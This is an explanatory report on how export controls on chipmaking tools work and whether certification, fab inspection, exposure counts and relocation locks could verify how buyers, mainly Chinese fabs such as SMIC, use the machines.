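# Certifying and verifying AI chips and chipmaking machines alongside export controls on manufacturing tools

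## What do export controls on chipmaking tools do, and what could certification add?

Export controls on chipmaking tools are government rules that require a company to get permission, usually a licence, before it ships a chipmaking machine to certain countries or customers. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan use them to slow China's production of the advanced chips that train and run AI. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements, such as the one an airliner needs before it carries passengers. Export controls apply mainly before a machine leaves the seller, but certification can also cover the years in which the buyer runs it, if the certifier keeps returning to check.

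### How chips are made, and who makes the machines

A factory called a fab builds chips in layers on a blank disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a deposition tool lays down a thin film, and another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography scanner then uses light to project a pattern from a plate, called a mask, onto the resist. A developer washes away part of the resist, and an etcher cuts the pattern into the film underneath. Other machines implant atoms, polish the surface and measure the result. An advanced wafer goes through many hundreds of steps over roughly three months before another plant cuts it up and packages the chips.

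Very few firms make the critical machines. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, and it shares the market for the best older scanners with Nikon of Japan. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead in deposition, etching and measurement. New generations of tools take many years and billions of dollars to develop, and toolmakers depend on equally specialised suppliers, such as the German firm Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics. Fabs seldom switch toolmakers because they tune their recipes to particular machines and rely on the makers' engineers to keep them running. Some specialised parts come from the United States (ASML builds light sources in San Diego), which gives the US government leverage over machines that other countries export.

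Much of the dispute over China concerns the older scanners, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. A standard formula gives the finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k₁ covers all other process factors and cannot go below 0.25 for dense lines. A DUV immersion scanner uses 193-nanometre light and keeps water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. Its smallest possible half-pitch is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres, and fabs achieve 38 to 40. A standard EUV scanner uses 13.5-nanometre light and prints lines at a half-pitch of about 13 nanometres.

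The finest wires in "7-nanometre-class" chips have a half-pitch of around 20 nanometres, and the label no longer measures any actual part of the chip. A single DUV exposure cannot print wires that fine, so fabs use several, a technique called multi-patterning. A fab may split a layer over two masks, print and etch half of the lines, then print the other half in the gaps. Or it may print coarse lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines, leaving the sidewalls as a pattern twice as dense. Doing this twice makes the pattern four times as dense. Multi-patterning requires more passes through the scanner and more deposition and etching. It also spoils more chips, because every exposure has to land within a few nanometres of the one before. This alignment accuracy is called overlay, and the US rules of October 2023 sorted immersion scanners by it, with thresholds at 1.5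 and 2.4 nanometres. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has produced 7-nanometre-class chips for Huawei with DUV machines and no EUV.

A fab can use a scanner for 28-nanometre car chips, which need mostly single exposures, in the morning and for a layer of an AI processor in the afternoon. Nobody can tell from the scanner's data sheet which of these it is being used for.

### Three ways a control can bite

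The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, can restrict a sale because of the item, its use or the customer.

Item-based controls use the Commerce Control List, which describes goods by technical parameters. If a scanner or etcher meets the description, the seller needs a licence to export it to China, whoever the buyer is. These controls are the easiest to apply because the seller can tell from its own specifications whether a product is covered. They also encourage companies to design products just below the limits, as Nvidia and AMD did when they made less capable AI chips for the Chinese market.

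End-use controls cover machines that are not themselves restricted for export to China. A seller needs a licence if it knows the machine will help make "advanced-node" chips there. This means logic chips of the 16/14-nanometre class and below, and flash memory with 128 layers or more. The knowledge requirement weakens the control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), that standard and the opacity of Chinese business limit how far a firm has to investigate its customers' activities.

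Controls by end user work through the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need licences for goods others can buy freely. They apply only to the organisations listed. The strictest of the tool controls issued in December 2024 apply to 16 Chinese entities, the Congressional Research Service found, while ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a leading Chinese memory maker, is not on the list and can still buy US tools. In September 2025 BIS added several Chinese firms to the list after determining that they had been passing controlled tools to SMIC. A rule that would extend the list to any company at least half owned by listed firms is on hold until 10 January 2027 under a trade agreement with China.

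BIS introduced the current controls in stages. In October 2022, it restricted advanced chips and the tools used to make them. It added more detail in 2023, alongside negotiated Dutch and Japanese controls. In December 2024, it greatly extended the controls on foreign-made tools, covering even those that contain a single US chip. That extension relies on the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US law to goods made abroad if they derive from US technology.

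Enforcement mostly relies on the paperwork of a sale. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over 56 unlawful re-exports to SMIC through a South Korean subsidiary, involving tools worth about $126 million. That case concerned where the tools went. It is harder to find out what a buyer does with a tool it received lawfully, and the Congressional Research Service noted that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed end users in China at all. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* describes concern among sponsors of new legislation that SMIC, CXMT, Huawei and two other Chinese chipmakers buy equipment for older plants and later move it to more advanced ones.

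### The MATCH Act

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House on 2 April 2026. Its stated purpose is to stop China from buying from non-US suppliers what US firms may not sell, and its main targets are ASML, Nikon and Canon, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The version he introduced would have banned exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and named five Chinese firms in the statute itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

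On 8 December 2026 the act reappeared inside the annual US defence bill, in drafts that the House and Senate released separately but with identical export-control language. Stan (2026), in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*, set out the main terms:

- Allied countries have 150 days to match US controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, after which the United States applies its own rules to their companies' tools.
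- Anyone who services equipment at Chinese chip factories needs a licence.
- Factories in China that belong to non-Chinese companies are exempt.
- The rules expire after five years.

It is not law. As of 9 December neither chamber had voted on the negotiated text, though the House could do so that week, and *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) described Congress as on track to pass it within days. The Dutch government was still lobbying against it. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), former White House official Chris McGuire said that negotiators had softened the original, but that the new text would still stop the use of US technology in several critical tools that companies are allowed to export to China today.

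An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Baumgartner offered in June, shows how much can depend on the definitions. It gave allies 240 days, so its wording is only a guide to the December text. It applies "countrywide controls", a licence requirement with a presumption of denial, to "key chokepoint" equipment, defined as tools and components that no country of concern makes in high volume at comparable quality. Candidates include parts such as DUV light sources, optics, lasers and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. Servicing includes repair, calibration, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and advice on adjusting a process. A foreign-owned fab is exempt only if it existed when the act became law and a company based outside the countries of concern still owns and operates it.

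The June draft also uses "certify" repeatedly, always for statements by US officials to Congress, such as that allies have adopted matching controls. It does not require anyone to inspect a machine or to certify what a fab makes with it.

### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

Industrial certification is one form of conformity assessment, which means showing that something meets stated requirements. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines the field's terms. The table paraphrases five of these definitions and adds examples of what each term might mean for chipmaking.

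| Term | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining a characteristic of an object by a set procedure | Measuring a scanner's overlay on sample wafers |
| Inspection | Examining an object and judging whether it meets requirements | Matching the machines in a fab to the serial numbers on a licence |
| Certification | A third party's statement that an object meets requirements | A certificate that a production line makes nothing finer than 28-nanometre chips |
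| Accreditation | A third party's statement that a laboratory, inspector or certifier is competent and impartial | Formal recognition of the body that inspects the fab |
| Verification | Confirming with objective evidence that a claim is true | Comparing a fab's declared output with its machine logs |

In arms control and export control, "verification" has the wider meaning of gathering evidence, before and after a sale, on whether someone is complying with a condition. In the standard, "attestation" means issuing any statement of conformity, but computer engineers use it more narrowly for a message that a chip signs with a secret key stored inside it to prove its identity or state.

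The standard also sorts checks by who performs them. A toolmaker that declares its own scanner meets a specification is performing a first-party check. A second party has an interest in using the object, like a chip designer who audits the fab that will make its chips. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no such interest. Only third parties can certify, so a fab owner's written promise about end use, however detailed, is a first-party declaration rather than a certification.

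In an assessment, the assessor selects what to examine, determines the facts by testing or inspection, reviews the evidence and issues a statement. If the object can change afterwards, the assessor repeats some of these steps at intervals, which the standard calls surveillance. Surveillance would be most of the work for chipmaking tools, because a scanner that passed every check at installation can print finer layers a month later with new masks and a new recipe.

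Certification depends on a written requirement precise enough for two inspectors to agree on whether it is met. "No military use" is hard to define that precisely. It is much easier to specify that a machine must stay in its building and that the line it serves must print no wiring below a 40-nanometre half-pitch. The owner must also want the certificate enough to let inspectors in, and a buyer of controlled tools may not.

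### Where certification could join the controls

One use for certification is in sales that come with conditions. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, such as limits on where a tool is installed or what it makes, and a certificate could attest that the buyer is meeting them. Certification has no role in sales that officials refuse outright, so its scope depends on how much trade the law allows. The MATCH Act would narrow that scope for Chinese-owned fabs and leave it fairly wide for foreign-owned ones. The South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix run fabs in China that received US tools until the end of 2025 under the Validated End User programme, which let vetted sites import without separate licences. If an exemption depends on who owns and operates a plant, an auditor could check those facts every year.

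Machines already installed are a harder case because the sale is complete and any export licence has already been used. The Congressional Research Service noted that Chinese firms may also have stockpiled tools when they saw new rules coming. Governments still have some leverage because the machines need spare parts, software and visiting engineers. If servicing required a licence, a government could regularly ask for evidence before engineers travel. That only works if officials grant some of the licences, since a fab owner who expects a refusal gains nothing by letting an inspector in. The June draft of the MATCH Act, however, called for officials to review servicing applications from key Chinese fabs under the same presumption of denial as new exports.

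The third place is the chips themselves, both those that leave a fab and those that cross a border as finished goods. An examiner can open a chip, measure its wiring and work out what class of process made it, which gives evidence about the machines inside the fab. BIS judged in May 2025 that Huawei had probably developed its Ascend AI chips in breach of US controls, but it did not add the Huawei-linked fabs that produced them to the Entity List. US licensing already includes some conformity assessment of finished chips. When BIS approved exports of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, the reported terms included a test of the chips' capabilities by a third-party laboratory in the United States. Such a test cannot show where the chips end up. The Chip Security Act, part of the same defence bill as the MATCH Act, would have the Commerce Department require proof that smugglers have not diverted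 chips.

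## What would an inspector have to observe in a chip factory?

Chipmaking tools often come with the condition that the buyer will use them only for mature chips, meaning anything short of the advanced-node limits. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), includes such a condition in a licence exception. The exception lets suppliers send less sensitive equipment to certain Chinese fabs on the Entity List without applying for a licence for each shipment. Suppliers must notify BIS 45 days ahead, report each installation within 30 days and confirm every February that the fab is not using the equipment for advanced-node chips. The rule gives no method for finding out what the fab makes. BIS expected 306 confirmations a year and allowed five minutes for submitting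 each one.

A supplier could send that confirmation in good faith after seeing the machine where its engineers installed it, but the condition concerns the wafers that go through the machine. A scanner that handles 275 wafers an hour finishes a standard carrier of 25 in under six minutes. An inspector who spends a day beside it sees only the work the fab scheduled for that day.

### Two fabs and a warehouse

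A machine can stay where it was installed and still break the condition, and SMIC is the usual example. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reported that a "wafer bridge" with an automated overhead track joins two of SMIC's fabs. One is on the Entity List and makes advanced logic. The other can import many tools that the first cannot, on the grounds that it runs only mature processes. A wafer could start in the restricted fab, cross the bridge for an etching step on an unrestricted tool, and return, while the tool's serial number and address still matched the paperwork.

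The article infers this sharing from the layout. The Select Committee on the CCP (2024), a House committee on competition with China, repeated the account in a letter to the commerce secretary, but its source was the same article. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) named SMIC South as the producer of the 7-nanometre chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. That helps locate the advanced production but is not evidence about the bridge.

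Under BIS's December 2024 rule, if a bridge or tunnel connects a mature fab to an advanced one, suppliers must treat both as a single advanced facility, unless BIS has issued an advisory opinion that the building in question does not make advanced-node chips. The Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called this a new loophole. The default is stricter than treating the buildings separately, but Moolenaar has a point about the exemption, because an opinion on what a building produces could miss wafers that are sent there for only a few steps. Wafers can also move between buildings without a bridge, in sealed carriers that fit in a van. Patel and colleagues described one unlisted firm building a cleanroom across the street from a listed maker of advanced logic. An inspector would first have to decide which buildings count as one plant.

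The same article described an easier route, in which a supplier delivers tools to a warehouse and the buyer later moves them into any fab it likes. Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, told a House subcommittee that the Dutch government lets certain Chinese firms buy ASML's NXT:1980i scanner for mature chips, and that the machines then go into storage or onto advanced lines. Ball identified no particular plant or machine. The September 2025 Entity List additions are firmer evidence that intermediaries are used. Reuters' *US tech clampdown widens to 32 firms across Asia and Middle East* (2025) named GMC Semiconductor Technology (Wuxi) and Jicun Semiconductor Technology as two of the firms that had acquired US equipment for SMIC. A location check would expose the warehouse route, because the machine would be missing from its declared address, but it would not expose the bridge.

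BIS's penalties in 2026 give an idea of the evidence it can already act on. Kharon (2026), a company that researches sanctions risk, reported that almost every case involved goods sent to SMIC:

- In January, BIS fined the German company Exyte $1.5 million over its Chinese subsidiary's dealings with SMIC.
- In February came the $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, the second-largest penalty in the agency's history. Applied had part-built ion implanters in the United States and finished them in South Korea, wrongly believing that this took them outside US rules.
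- In March and April, the health-care company Solventum and a California firm, Coastal PVA Technology, settled for more than $1.5 million each. Coastal had sold polyvinyl alcohol brushes to two SMIC units, partly through distributors.

Selling to a listed company without a licence is itself the violation, so BIS did not need to show what SMIC made with the implanters or the brushes. Enforcing a condition about mature chips would require showing what the factory made with its tools.

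### Evidence from the machine

The simplest thing to observe is a serial number in a known place. Checking it shows that the buyer still has the machine and reveals little beyond the plant's size and layout, but it can mislead if the owner has moved the important parts into another machine. Grunewald points out in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that chipmaking tools are large and expensive and people rarely smuggle them across borders, so an auditor would mainly have to verify who is using them and for what.

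An inventory of the whole fab is more informative than one machine's nameplate. BIS tells suppliers to be suspicious when a mature fab orders equipment that only advanced production needs, and an inspector could apply the same test to the machines on the floor. For instance, BIS considers dense carbon hard masks (tough films that guide the etcher) critical for multi-patterning, and tools that find defects of 21 nanometres or less critical for advanced production. The test is less useful for some ion implanters and measuring tools, which BIS put under lighter controls because mature fabs have legitimate uses for them. An inventory also gives competitors a good idea of the fab's capacity and plans.

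An inspector would have to observe a scanner's configuration, because its model name does not determine what it can do. When ASML (2014) introduced the NXT:1965Ci immersion scanner, it said the machine could be upgraded to match the performance of the next model up and that model's successor. *The right moves to 10 nanometer and beyond* (van den Brink, 2014), a set of slides by ASML's technology chief, lists "System Node Extension" packages for finer chips and separate packages for higher speed. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* now describes the NXT:1980Fi as a machine for "mid-critical layers" and uses "advanced nodes" only for newer models. Yet the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that Chinese firms bought close to 90 immersion scanners in 2024, mostly from the 1980Fi series, and that such machines can make 7-nanometre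 chips with multi-patterning.

An inspector would need the list of installed options, the software version and a fresh measurement of overlay. The overlay measurement can mislead because it depends partly on other equipment, such as instruments that measure a wafer's shape before exposure or its alignment afterwards and feed corrections to the scanner. An owner could also disable an upgrade before a visit and restore it later. Most of the secrets at risk belong to the toolmaker, which may be more willing to share them with its own government than a fab would be to share its secrets.

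Service logs cover the time between inspectors' visits. Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and ASML often provides it on site. Its engineers can see where a machine is, how heavily the fab has used it and whether anyone has modified it. BIS already lists as a warning sign a request to service a tool that a third party has modified for more advanced work. The logs also reveal utilisation and breakdowns, which competitors would like to know about. The logs stop being useful if the owner switches to its own technicians. ASML also earns money from the customer, so it is not an independent third party in conformity assessment terms. The American Enterprise Institute wants allied governments to end all servicing of capable scanners in China. The machines would then deteriorate, but the outsiders who see them most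 often would also lose access.

### Recipes, masks and supplies

A recipe is the set of instructions for one step, which on a scanner includes the mask, the dose of light and the focus. The full sequence of recipes, called the process flow, is the closest thing to direct evidence for an inspector, because it lists several exposures for a single layer wherever the fab uses multi-patterning. A single recipe is much less useful, because each exposure in a multi-patterned layer prints a pattern the scanner can make in one pass, so on its own it looks like mature production.

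An inspector would have to compare a fab's process flow with actual wafers, because the label on a process can mislead. Patel and colleagues reported that the memory maker CXMT renamed a process from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19, and that a new way of calculating half-pitch in the 2023 US rules took it outside the controls, though the process itself had not changed. Fabs guard their flows more closely than almost anything else they own because each one contains years of trial and error, and a Chinese fab would assume that whatever a US-approved inspector learned could reach its rivals.

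A single mask, like a single recipe, is weak evidence on its own, because no mask for an immersion scanner carries a pattern finer than the scanner can print in one exposure. The inspector therefore has to look at the whole set. Van den Brink's slides show one layer of a 7-nanometre process split over nine masks. A fab's mask library records which masks it holds and how often it loads them, so an inspector could count the masks per layer without seeing any patterns. But the owner could defeat the count by keeping incriminating masks in another building or registering them under different products. The inspector would learn more by opening the mask boxes, but the patterns belong to the fab's customers, who would also have to consent.

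Multi-patterning also uses more light-sensitive resist, deposition gases and cleaning materials per wafer. Suppliers' invoices could show the increase without anyone entering the fab, and the Coastal case shows that BIS can trace even brushes. But invoices don't show which line used the goods, and a fab can stockpile or switch to Chinese suppliers. Purchases also give clues about the chemistry of a process. Export-control specialist Fisher-Owens told Kharon that until recently exporters could require Chinese distributors to name their customers, but that this will be harder now that Beijing has told companies to ignore certain US sanctions.

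### Counting exposures

An inspector needs far less access to secrets to count exposures, meaning the number of times a scanner has run a wafer through, whatever the pattern. A machine that handles 275 wafers an hour and never stops would make 275 × 24 × 365 passes a year, or about 2.4 million, which the American Enterprise Institute uses as a theoretical ceiling. Real output is lower. According to SPIE's *Lithography continues to drive Moore's law*, an older and slower ASML scanner processed a record 1.5 million wafers in a year, which also suggests that ASML can know the count.

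The table uses the figures in Van den Brink's slides for lithography steps and overlay checks per wafer, and divides 1.5 million passes by the number of lithography steps per wafer.

| Process | Lithography steps per wafer | Overlay checks per wafer | Wafers from 1.5 million passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 6 | 7 | 250,000 |
| 20 nm | 8 | 9–11 | 187,500 |
| 10 nm | 23 | 36–40 | 65,000 |
| 7 nm, immersion only | 34 | 59–65 | 44,000 |

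These are projections from 2014 and cover only the most critical layers. The 34 steps at 7 nanometres come from seven layers, but the American Enterprise Institute puts the total for a whole 7-nanometre chip at more than 80. An auditor would need figures for the fab's own processes and would have to count immersion scanners separately, because including simpler machines would make the difference look smaller. The difference also depends on China's lack of EUV. With EUV, the slides put the 7-nanometre figure at nine steps, barely more than a mature line needs.

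Suppose a fab declares a 28-nanometre line that starts 15,000 wafers a month, or 180,000 a year, and sends all of its critical layers through one scanner. At six passes per wafer, the counter should read about 1.08 million after a year. It would show the same total if the fab had instead made 31,800 wafers of 7-nanometre chips, at 34 passes each. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor needs to divide the total by a wafer count from another source, such as purchases of blank wafers or sales of finished chips.

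A mixed line is harder to catch. If a share *f* of the wafers is secretly 7-nanometre, the average becomes:

passes per wafer = 6 + 28*f*

At a share of 10 percent, the average is 8.8, which is nearly 50 percent too high. At 1 percent, it is 6.28, less than 5 percent too high. Fabs routinely strip and re-expose misaligned wafers and run test wafers. If an auditor allowed 5 percent for this work, the fab could hide about 1,900 advanced wafers a year.

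A fab could hide more by making a false declaration. If it said that the line made 20-nanometre chips, which are still mature under the US definition, but really made 28-nanometre ones, the auditor would expect eight passes per wafer. That would leave room for 7-nanometre production on one wafer in 14, or about 12,900 wafers a year. With 60 large processor dies per wafer and a yield of 20 percent, the fab would get around 154,000 working dies, about a tenth of the 1.6 million that Huawei is aiming for in 2026. The assumed yield is the low figure that the American Enterprise Institute gives for SMIC's still harder 5-nanometre process.

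Wafer starts show how busy a fab is and, when compared with sales, its yield, which is among the most sensitive numbers in the business. They can also be manipulated. A fab could run blank wafers through the scanner once each to lower the average number of passes per wafer, and fewer than six blanks would offset one 7-nanometre wafer. The auditor would therefore have to account for the chips that left the plant as well as the wafers that entered it.

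If 7-nanometre wafers cross the SMIC bridge from the building next door, receive six exposures and return, the scanner's average stays at six exposures per wafer. To detect them, the auditor would have to compare the identity codes of the wafers the scanner handled with the codes of wafers that started in the scanner's building.

BIS already requires a similar balance for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. An exporter may send some types to certain packaging plants in China, but the finished packages must come back, and the exporter must compare the number of memory units sent with the number returned. If the gap exceeds 1 percent, the exporter must stop further shipments until it explains the difference, and it must report an unexplained gap to BIS within 60 days. This works because the exporter can count both what it sends and what comes back. In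 a fab, the owner holds both sets of figures and could edit them together, although a tamper-resistant counter inside the scanner would make that harder.

Random sampling could detect advanced wafers that averages would miss. If one wafer in 14 is advanced, an inspector who draws 41 wafers at random over the year and measures their lines under an electron microscope has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one advanced wafer. If the share is 1 percent, the inspector needs about 300 wafers. The true numbers would be somewhat higher, because a wafer early in production may not yet carry its finest lines. The draw also has to be random, and a fab can prevent that by pausing the advanced work whenever inspectors arrive.

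### Evidence from outside the cleanroom

An inspector can easily meter a fab's electricity without learning many of its secrets. Multi-patterning uses more energy per wafer because it adds exposure, deposition and etching steps, so a fab that switched to it might draw more power for the same declared output. The signal is weak, though, because the cleanroom's fans, pumps and chillers run day and night whatever the fab is making. A meter can show that an idle plant has started running, but it might not distinguish a new production line from a change of product.

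Finished chips are the only strong evidence that needs no permission from the fab. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, Abt described how TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found 7-nanometre features in a Bitcoin-mining processor made by SMIC. A teardown reveals a chip's structures, materials and dimensions, but Abt wrote that there is no way to identify the tools that made it. A teardown can therefore prove that SMIC makes advanced chips somewhere, but it cannot link them to a particular scanner. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* reported that a later analysis of SMIC's N+3 process found about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, more than TSMC achieves on a comparable process that uses EUV, though several other key dimensions remained unknown. Teardowns expose designs and some process details, but competitors can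 already buy the same chips. Teardowns also miss chips that never reach the open market, such as processors for military use, and they come months after the fab made the chip.

### Fab monitoring in proposals for AI agreements

Some researchers have considered fab inspection as a way to verify international agreements that limit the development of dangerous AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements. Six would track chip production, and three include fab inspections. Only two include export controls on chipmaking equipment.

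The scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient would track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Governments would halt production at any fab that inspectors could not track, and would by default refuse transfers of chipmaking equipment to places outside the scheme. The scheme relies on there being few companies to monitor, because TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, three firms make high-bandwidth memory and ASML alone makes EUV machines. Koopmanschap and Barten judged that nobody can build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex. They expect secret fabs to become easier to build if dangerous AI comes to need fewer or simpler chips, and suggest tracking the chipmaking machines as well.

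Inspectors would visit fabs that openly make AI chips and count their output. This is easier than checking a mature-only condition on a tool, which requires proving that a fab is *not* making something. An agreement would also provide the right to enter and the threat of a shutdown, neither of which BIS has over a fab in Shanghai. Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment left out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may be the larger part of the difficulty for Chinese fabs.

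### Can anyone control end use after delivery?

Patel and colleagues concluded that governments should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable and assume that nobody can control end use once equipment is in the country. McGuire (2025) likewise told Congress that only country-wide restrictions on every tool capable of advanced production would reliably hold China back. On this view, inspection is irrelevant, and governments should base export controls on what a machine can do rather than on what the buyer promises.

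The objection holds against the checks in use now, since a supplier's yearly confirmation would not reveal a wafer crossing a bridge. It is less convincing against exposure counts, wafer identities and random samples used together. These could expose a fab that used a whole scanner for 7-nanometre work, and probably one that used a fourteenth of its wafers for it, but they might well miss a share of 1 percent. All three also depend on the fab's owner, who keeps the logs and decides which buildings inspectors may enter. Teardowns don't depend on the owner, but they cannot tie a chip to a machine.

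Even a successful inspection finds diversion only after it has happened. A scanner making 1.5 million passes a year can print the critical layers for about 3,700 wafers of 7-nanometre chips a month, so six months of undetected diversion would yield about 22,000 wafers. The inspector cannot take the scanner away, but suppliers and their governments can refuse parts, service and further sales. Patel and colleagues estimated that a strict US ban on sales and service would leave existing Chinese fabs severely handicapped, or even inoperable, within six months, which counts against their own conclusion. If they are right, suppliers keep considerable power over a machine after delivery, as long as the owner expects support to continue in return for compliance.

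## Can a machine report or enforce the conditions of its own sale?

Some Japanese manufacturers of machine tools, the lathes and mills that cut metal, build an export condition into the machine itself. Governments control the most accurate machine tools because they can shape parts for missiles and nuclear weapons. In December 2007 the US arm of Yamazaki Mazak announced that the group had begun fitting a relocation detector to every new machine, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007). If someone moves one of these machines, it will not run again until the maker supplies a code.

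### How a relocation detector works

A detector consists of an accelerometer, an instrument that measures turning, and a circuit that requires a password, according to METI's *Update on Japan’s Export Controls* (2024), slides from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. A Taiwanese specification for similar devices, *移機檢知系統功能規格* (2024), gives more detail on how the parts work together:

1. The sensor measures how far the machine has moved. A backup power supply keeps it recording while the machine is switched off.
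2. If the distance exceeds a set limit, the controller locks the operating screen or the button that starts a cutting cycle.
3. The owner asks the maker or seller to unlock the machine.
4. The maker checks the new site. A service engineer connects a laptop to the machine, and the maker's reviewer confirms the laptop's location and the recorded distance over the internet.
5. If the maker approves, it unlocks the machine and registers the new position. On Mazak's machines the pass code changes with every move, American Machinist reported, so an old code is useless.

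The detector stops a moved machine from working, but it doesn't necessarily report the move. If the owner never asks for a code, the maker may not find out.

The machine-tool maker DMG MORI adds satellite positioning. According to its *Export Control*, the company's machines stay locked until staff register the coordinates of the installation site and the name of the employee who will visit. That employee takes a second reading on site and confirms that the coordinates match. A similar lock on chipmaking tools would block the warehouse route described earlier, because a machine delivered to one address could not start work at another.

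The Taiwanese specification also includes a cheaper version with no motion sensor. Three to six months after delivery, the controller displays a QR code, which the customer scans with a phone so that the maker can check the phone's location. The machine locks if nobody enters a valid code within seven days. A phone's location doesn't prove where the machine is, so the specification also requires the maker or someone it trusts to visit and enter the code in person.

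### The promise behind the lock

The buyer makes promises about the machine's use and resale as well as its location. *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), a guide from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, reproduces a typical assurance, which limits the machine to civil use and bars the buyer from reselling, moving or re-exporting it without the seller's written consent.

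Japan tied the detector to this promise in METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2010), a notice on consent for moving exported machine tools. The maker must guarantee that the detector will disable the machine after a move to another factory, building or floor. The maker keeps the password and can release it only with the exporter's agreement. The exporter agrees to check that the user is still keeping the end-use promises. In return, the buyer's assurance can omit the usual requirement for consent to moves within the country, as long as ownership and rights of use stay the same.

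In conformity assessment terms, the maker's guarantee is a first-party declaration. The notice does not call for an independent laboratory to test the detector.

The detector also cannot show what the machine makes. A lathe that cuts missile parts where it was first installed never triggers the lock. JMTBA's *Respond to end-users of machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024) therefore asks dealers who visit customers on other business to check whether the machine still has the same user, whether anyone has altered it, and whether another company in the building does military work.

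### How well has it worked?

The public evidence is thin and mostly indirect. In 2014 METI made detectors a condition of "stock sales" to a large group of countries. In a stock sale, a local dealer buys a machine before finding a customer. CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), a letter from a Japanese export-control association, attributed the change to repeated breaches of buyers' assurances. METI also opened up stock sales to China and India under this condition, which suggests that it had some confidence in the lock.

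CISTEC wanted METI to drop the requirement for seven Asian markets. Its members said detectors made small lathes uncompetitive on price, and that firms without local service networks had to send staff from Japan to enter passwords. They also objected to burdening honest dealers because of other dealers' breaches.

In another letter, *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), JMTBA and CISTEC acknowledged that machine tools accounted for almost all breaches of assurances. They asked METI not to count an unauthorised move or resale as a breach if the detector had locked the machine. Exporters would prove this with photographs of the machine, the lock message and the serial number. JMTBA and CISTEC argued that a locked machine poses no security risk because it cannot cut anything. That is right while the lock holds, but a photograph proves only that the machine was locked at the time.

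METI has since made machine tools with detectors eligible for a type of bulk licence when they are bound for certain countries, according to its *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025). A bulk licence covers many shipments with one permit. Regulators could likewise ease licensing for chipmaking tools that carry a certified device.

Some Japanese machines have nevertheless reached prohibited or worrying users. Nikkei used Chinese state media footage to identify a nuclear laboratory technician operating an advanced Japanese machine tool, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Western machine tools evade sanctions to fuel China’s nuclear program*. Products from DMG MORI may also have reached a Chinese nuclear research site, according to Table.Media's *German machines in China’s nuclear program* (2023). Japan later added the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops nuclear weapons, to its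 list of organisations of concern, according to Daily Mirror's *Japan adds Chinese nuclear weapons lab and others to WMD concern list*.

A larger case came to light in August 2025. *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms* (Prots, 2025) cites Ukraine's sanctions commissioner as saying that more than 300 Tsugami machines had gone missing after their sale to Chinese companies. Investigators had traced about 30 to Russia. Japan told Tsugami to stop supporting the machines in Russia, since nobody could disable them remotely. METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) acknowledges that Japanese machine tools have helped to produce conventional weapons since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

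None of these accounts records whether the machines had relocation detectors, so they don't show that the locks failed. The machines may have had no detectors, the locks may have failed, or someone may have cleared the locks. A certifier would need to know which of these happened, and how many machines locked after an unauthorised move and never ran again.

### Software keys on scanners

A fab can misuse a scanner without moving it, so a toolmaker might instead limit what the machine can do. A software key is a code or file that a program checks before unlocking a machine or one of its features. With keys, a toolmaker can deliver hardware capable of higher speed or better overlay but leave those capabilities switched off. The ASML upgrade packages described earlier show how much a scanner's performance can change after delivery.

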